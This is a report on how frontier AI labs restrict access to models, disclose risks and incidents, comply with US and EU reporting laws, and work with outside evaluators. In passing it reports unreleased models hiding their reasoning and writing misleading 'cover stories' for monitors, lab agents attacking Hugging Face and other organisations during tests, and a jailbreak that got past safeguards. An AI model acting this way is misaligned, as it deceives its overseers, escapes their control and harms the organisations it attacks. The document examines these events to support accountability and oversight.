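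The safeguards also affect people with harmless requests. Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged that the classifiers send some of these requests to the older model. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two models have identical weights, and the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic published both scores in one table, so customers can at least see the difference.

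Hosted access proved easy to interrupt. Before the June launch, more than 1,000 hours of testing had failed to produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on all kinds of requests. Soon after the launch, however, a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls. Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in "over 99% of cases". If people had been able to download the weights, neither Anthropic nor the government could have stopped them from using the model while the company worked on a fix.

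This control reduces customers' privacy. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to help detect new attacks, which may exclude regulated industries that must opt out of data retention. Anthropic also makes Fable 5 less useful to anyone who seems to be building a competing frontier model, without telling them. This restriction protects Anthropic's business at least as clearly as it protects the public. It also makes some outside tests hard to interpret, because an AI researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or Anthropic is limiting it.

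### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026, after it became the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

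OpenAI also staged the release. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said that selected organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards later, through a programme called Daybreak. When it staged GPT-2, the public got weaker models first. OpenAI could offer Astra, its strongest model, while withholding particular abilities because it kept the weights on computers it controlled.

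### Keeping the strongest models internal

Some employees doubt that such restrictions will be enough for the next models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

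Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. One proposal, which Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also describes, would let outsiders benefit from the models through products for business, science and mathematics, without access to the models' full capabilities.

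Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but it doesn't prevent harm from the model's own actions or from the company's use of it. Anthropic said in its reply to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. For example, unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and computers, which a model used by customers normally wouldn't.

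Mills's sources are anonymous, and her report doesn't show how common each view is among the companies' staff. But in the replies she quotes, the companies don't dispute the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so harmed the company.

### Why internal models require more disclosure

When a lab withholds a model, outsiders can't test it and learn only what the company publishes or its employees reveal. If the model were public, many people could discover whether it cheats or has weak safeguards. Solaiman notes that a developer can choose flattering examples of a closed system, and that outsiders may not even know the system exists.

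Crootof answers that a lab can keep a model private and still explain what the model can do and why the lab is withholding it. Others can then judge whether the reasons are credible. For an internal model, they would also need to know what the company uses it for, which other systems it can reach, and what happened when it got out of control. US Representative Greg Casar responded to the Axios report by saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

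### Who gains power from selective access

Selective access can reduce misuse, but it also gives the selected users an advantage. Glasswing's partners can search their systems for flaws with a tool that a small business can't use. Chris Boehm, of the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle for the industry" when only 200 organisations have it. Solaiman writes that the company limiting access still makes the critical decisions, which helps concentrate power.

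The concentration is greatest when a model stays internal, because the developer is then its only user. The developer could use the model to build a better one or to compete with its own customers, while universities and smaller companies have nothing comparable.

A supporter of selective access can reply that general release would also help attackers. This is a strong argument for Mythos's cyber abilities, at least until open-weight models catch up. But it only justifies choosing users carefully, and someone other than the developer could choose them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. If the developer decides, outside testers might fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

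A government could also choose the users, though Clark warns that governments rarely give back powers they are given. The US government's role in Glasswing already raises this concern for organisations in other countries, which may depend on its goodwill as well as Anthropic's. A board with members from several countries might reduce that dependence, but the board would have no say over a model that the company never offers to outsiders unless its authority also covered internal use.

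## What labs report about safety and incidents

Outsiders depend on a lab's own reports even when its models are public, because only the developer can see how a model behaves without its safeguards and how customers misuse it. Leading developers report on these subjects in system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. California and the European Union now require some of this reporting, and New York will from January 2027.

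### System cards, frameworks and risk reports

A system card covers the tests, risks and safeguards of a single model. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities a company would consider dangerous and what it would do about them. In a risk report, the company considers its models together and makes a case for how much risk they pose.

| Document | When it appears | What an outside reader can check |
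|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually when the model is released | Some test results, if the model is public and the developer published its prompts |
| Safety framework | Before the dangers it describes, with frequent revisions | Whether the wording has changed, and whether promised documents appeared on time |
| Risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence given, but rarely the evidence itself |

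Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anyone can use Fable 5, but repeating this assessment would require Mythos 5 without its biological safeguards, a version Anthropic gives only to selected users.

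Readers also have to rely on Anthropic's choice of threshold. The company revised this one on 26 May, two weeks before the system card appeared, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Readers can compare the old wording with the new but can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

Some of these judgements are difficult even for the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

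### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

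Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI reports a second argument, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop if one of its models crossed a threshold, so it had a reason to conclude that none had.

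The new version also dropped a promise about automated research. If a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. The company removed this requirement two weeks after announcing that such a model had become hard to rule out. It later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

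Researchers at GovAI first reacted badly to the change to Anthropic's policy but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it weaken its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. But they also worried that other companies would drop their promises without adopting the new reporting that Anthropic offered in exchange.

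Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

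Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also consider this threshold met if the rate of AI progress doubled, probably because of automated research. Suppose better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective.

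In July 2026, Anthropic added that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down enough to keep overall progress constant. AI could therefore be doing much of the company's research without triggering the promise.

### How the new reports work

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal models that it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes internal models that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic finds that an internal model is significantly riskier than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

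Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then decide whether it is adequate and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors.

The rules are stricter if Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. If Anthropic also thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers would then at least learn that the company considers the overall danger high, even if it carries on.

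Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters, and for this method to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself. GovAI criticizes the new system in general for this kind of self-assessment, saying that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework".

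### The August 2026 risk report

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. This makes disagreement easier, because a reader who doubts one claim can see which conclusions depend on it. The company also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

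The report raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model the company had no plans to release. Outsiders can't examine Model 2, so they can assess Anthropic's reasoning about it but not most of the facts. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and found that its reasoning did not adequately support its conclusion.

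Risk reports can disclose failures that outside testers have no way to find. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this by testing Claude as an ordinary customer, because the filters were working for customers.

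It also shows how easily a report can miss something. The filters were still off when Anthropic published its February report, and the public learned of the failure about four months after it ended. A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, and when a report lists no failures, readers can't tell whether there were none or the company didn't look hard enough.

Even an accurate report can soon be out of date. Anthropic published this one on 14 August, but it covered the company's models only up to 15 July, the longest gap the policy allows. Claude Opus 5 came out between those dates, so the report didn't have to include it. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

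### What companies may leave out

Anthropic allows itself to redact risk reports for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping the public safe and preserving someone's privacy. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it redacted passages that would have made misuse more likely and others that would have revealed commercial information without enough benefit to the public.

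Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. Readers then know that something is missing, but they can't tell from a reason such as "trade secret" whether the passage would have changed their minds.

Under the same revision, Anthropic promises the complete text to at least 200 people, rather than to all employees with ordinary clearance as before. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the assessment but too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grows. As with other need-to-know rules, it matters a lot whether those 200 people come from different teams.

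### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and other companies don't have to copy it. Legal duties are harder to escape. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice details how developers can meet the EU's requirements.

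| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | A safety framework from large developers, and a report on each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed |
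| What the authority gets | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports, and a statement of who owns the company | Incident reports, the full safety documents, and technical documentation on request |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other legal duties | Similar grounds | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
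| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to $1 million for one violation in California and up to $600 million in the EU.

Under SB 53, large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. They must also follow their published frameworks and must not make false statements about catastrophic risks. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that a developer can put the required information about a new model in the model's system card. Some of the information that companies used to publish voluntarily in system cards is therefore now compulsory in California.

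When a Californian developer redacts information, it must say what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years. A regulator who suspects abuse can therefore compare the two versions, but a reader of a voluntary report can't.

Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York's legislators replaced much of it with text from California's law. The final version omits outside audits and lowers the fines, but keeps the 72-hour deadline, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The office could therefore add detail later without a new law. Large developers will pay for its work, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing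 for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

The EU relies most on private disclosure. A developer that follows the code of practice for the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office its complete framework and a safety report on each of its riskiest models, but it has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

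### Which incidents count

California's deadline applies only to "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists cases in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might count only under this last category, if at all. The EU's code is broader here because it lists cyberattacks among the serious incidents that a developer must report within five days.

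A Californian incident report is a short document that gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from the company's own use of a model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the report and may share it with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. But the law exempts these reports from public records requests, so other developers might not learn from the incidents. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the details removed.

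Confidentiality may make companies more candid, because a full account won't immediately reach their competitors and customers. The same applies to the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to California every three months. These summaries matter more as companies use their strongest models internally without releasing them. But the public has to trust that the office has the time and expertise to read them.

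### Voluntary promises and legal ones

A developer can limit its legal exposure by keeping its strongest promises out of the document that the law requires. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy states that it doesn't use California's definition of catastrophic risk. If Anthropic failed to publish a risk report on time, it would break its own policy but not necessarily the law.

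According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised this arrangement, describing the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a company that faces penalties for every broken promise will make fewer ambitious ones. Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the most important measures rather than cover every legal obligation. Still, the compliance framework is the first place to look for what the company must do.

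### Federal attempts to override the states

The US government has not overridden either state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House asked Congress for a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute.

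Federal pressure has still affected other states. Utah considered a bill that would have required the largest developers to provide safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate after passing a House committee without opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has considered several ways to limit state laws. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have suspended some of them for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

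In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a federal minimum standard instead, which would leave stricter state laws in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could presumably keep its 72-hour rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not yet released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

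Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a minimum standard more likely than a ban on stricter laws. Until Congress passes a law, companies should expect to comply with both states' laws.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

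Neither change simply measures how open companies were. For the first edition, the researchers themselves searched for information on ten developers. Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, using reports the researchers had asked them to submit. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 items. Much of the rise probably came from asking, which is encouraging because it suggests that companies had been withholding some information for no strong reason.

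Changes in measurement explain part of the 2025 fall in scores, but some companies' scores fell sharply. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's dropped from 60 to 31. It concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, because the industry has no consistent incentive to be transparent.

Companies have disclosed least about the resources that go into their models. In 2024 they earned 46% of the points for disclosing these, compared with 61% for the models themselves and 65% for their distribution and use. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were still among their least open about training data, computing power, and what happens after release, such as how people use the models and with what effects. SB 53 won't change this much, because the reports it requires on new models don't have to cover data or computing power. The EU requires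 a summary of training data, which addresses one of the gaps.

The Index scores disclosure, not safety. A company that published evidence of its safeguards failing would earn the same point as one whose evidence showed them working. Anthropic's admission about its biological weapons filters made the company more transparent, but the failure itself was dangerous. IBM's very high score means that outsiders have more information for judging the safety of its models than they have for OpenAI's, not that IBM's models are safer.

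### Two incidents in 2026

Outsiders learned of the attack on Hugging Face within days, but months passed before the government learned of an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July 2026 | June 2026 |
| First disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face to the public | September, by OpenAI to the government |
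| Time taken | Three days after the attack ended | Between two and four months |

Hugging Face announced the attack quickly because it had discovered the attack itself. It had records of what had happened on its systems, and it needed to warn its customers, which it could do without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

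In the Medicare case, the report came from OpenAI. When nobody outside the developer knows about an incident, disclosure has to wait until the developer notices it, works out what it means and decides to tell someone. Unlike a victim, the developer may also have reasons to delay telling anyone. A disclosure by Anthropic fits this pattern. In July 2026, the company announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

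These cases are too few to prove a rule, and the first disclosures went to different audiences. Hugging Face's early warning also left out the most important fact, that an AI company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood did not publish detailed reports until 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

Legal deadlines would speed up only part of this process, because they start when a company discovers an incident or learns enough to recognise it. If a reporting duty had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, when it identified its agents, it would not have shortened the time before that date.

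| Rule | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code, five days for a cyberattack | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 4 August |

All three dates are well before the detailed reports, so a deadline could have led OpenAI to give the government an early account. But New York's law was not yet in force, and it is debatable whether California's definition covers the attack. The EU's rules apply to companies that sell models there, but unreleased models carried out the attack.

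Whether a deadline would have helped in the Medicare case depends on when OpenAI discovered the access. If it did so in June, a 72-hour rule would have brought the report months earlier. If it did so only in September, it could have met every deadline in the table and still reported a problem that was months old. The dates of the incident and the report don't show which happened, so a useful incident report should also give the date of discovery. California's form requires only the date of the incident.

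Faster detection depends on developers searching records of what their models do. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If such a system worked, the company could discover an incident without waiting for a victim to complain. A reporting rule that counts time only from discovery gives a company little reason to build such a system, because searching less leaves it with fewer incidents to report.

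## Outside evaluators and control over what they publish

Readers of a company's safety reports can't check evidence that the company keeps secret. An outside evaluator can study that evidence under a confidentiality agreement, then tell the public whether it supports the company's claims.

An outside evaluator's opinion is worth little if the company can suppress it or showed the evaluator only favourable evidence. The terms of the evaluation therefore matter a great deal. METR, the non-profit that uses animal codenames to protect companies' secrets, usually publishes its terms along with its findings, so its reviews show how the process works.

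### A review from contract to publication

In February 2026, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic chose the reviewer, as companies usually do, and had worked with METR on a similar pilot in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes the steps that followed.

Anthropic and METR had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, though METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. But METR could say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

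On 11 February, a small team at METR received the complete draft, including the passages Anthropic proposed to redact. The team also saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. METR's team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.

Some of the answers reassured METR. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments, the tasks a model practises on, for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, but that people had done a basic check of those. This and other details led METR to downgrade a significant objection to a minor one.

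Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. In an answer to METR, Anthropic said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

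METR found one weakness by comparing two public documents. The sabotage report said that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to the system card, three of them had first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, though METR couldn't tell how much.

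METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its own report in response and returned it on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted an updated review for Anthropic's approval, having dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. During approval, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training between models, but made no other redactions.

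METR published both versions of its review on 12 March and recommends the earlier one, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. Readers who see only the final version of a review can't tell how many problems the company would have missed without help.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about the supporting claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it was more confident overall because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

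### Four tests for redactions

METR applied four tests to the passages that Anthropic wanted to withhold.

| Test | Question | METR's answer for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons accurate? | Mostly, with reservations about two labels |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could have released part of one |
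| Materiality | Did the withheld text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, though METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

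These complaints are small, but only someone who has read the missing passages can make them. For readers who haven't seen those passages, the materiality test is the most useful of the four, because it shows whether the public version contains enough to support the conclusion.

METR had used the same tests in its pilot, where two redactions did matter. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they concerned how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was entitled to withhold the details but recommended that it summarise them. The public report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase, but did not give the figure.

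For the pilot, METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its argument depended on. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

The four tests cover only what a company removes from a report, so a company can avoid an awkward redaction by leaving the subject out of its first draft. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR learned from private correspondence several things that weren't in Anthropic's report, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them.

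Despite these limits, METR has published an unfavourable verdict on Anthropic, in its May 2026 review of the February risk report.

### Secrets from four companies

A review of one company's report can't show whether its problems are common across the industry. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the pilot's terms.

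Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. It also provided confidential information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could reveal. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor changes in response to their comments, but no company had a right to approve the text.

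This gave METR more independence than its earlier agreements, but the companies kept two protections. First, any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell from the report whether another company started and then withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the report will give too favourable an impression overall, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

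Second, companies could redact their information or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that it had not noted the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted. METR stood by its conclusions but said that the pilot's design did not provide robust accountability.

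### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

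Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

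Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

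The replies narrow the dispute but do not settle it. Reuters's sources were anonymous, but Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, it can control much of a report even without a right to approve it.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR, which works with several competing companies, disclosed that in March somebody stole a key that gave access to public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that it had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But the information a lab most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, is often what an evaluator needs to judge the danger.

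For their outside report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

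The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions in writing and redacting the report reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator can therefore soften a report even when the company can't force it to. Changes of tone are harder to disclose than redactions because they leave no gap in the text.

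### METR's terms and Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October, METR proposed terms for future assessments. Developers would let evaluators interview staff in private and publish without long delays. Evaluators would be open about limits on their access and about any redactions.

Anthropic announced its own arrangements the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to study the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Reuters describes three tiers of access.

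| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Close to an employee's access | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. An evaluator that wants more access and freedom therefore has a reason not to annoy the company in its first report.

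METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified, though it can't reveal the missing text. The public couldn't tell who was right, but a company that has advertised its openness would probably want to avoid such a complaint.

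The six employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share details when the need is strong enough. The team also can't share what it learns with other METR staff, including those working with Anthropic on different projects.

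Limits on access are harder to assess than redactions. METR can judge whether a redacted passage matters because it has read the passage, but it can only guess whether information it has never seen would have changed its conclusions.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI safety.

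Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

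Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a month, for example, Apollo could check the system's records. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

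Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team meets. Transluce, for example, has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In October, METR had proposed an assessment that would ideally include access to the code and infrastructure available to an employee studying the same questions, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms concern terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves.

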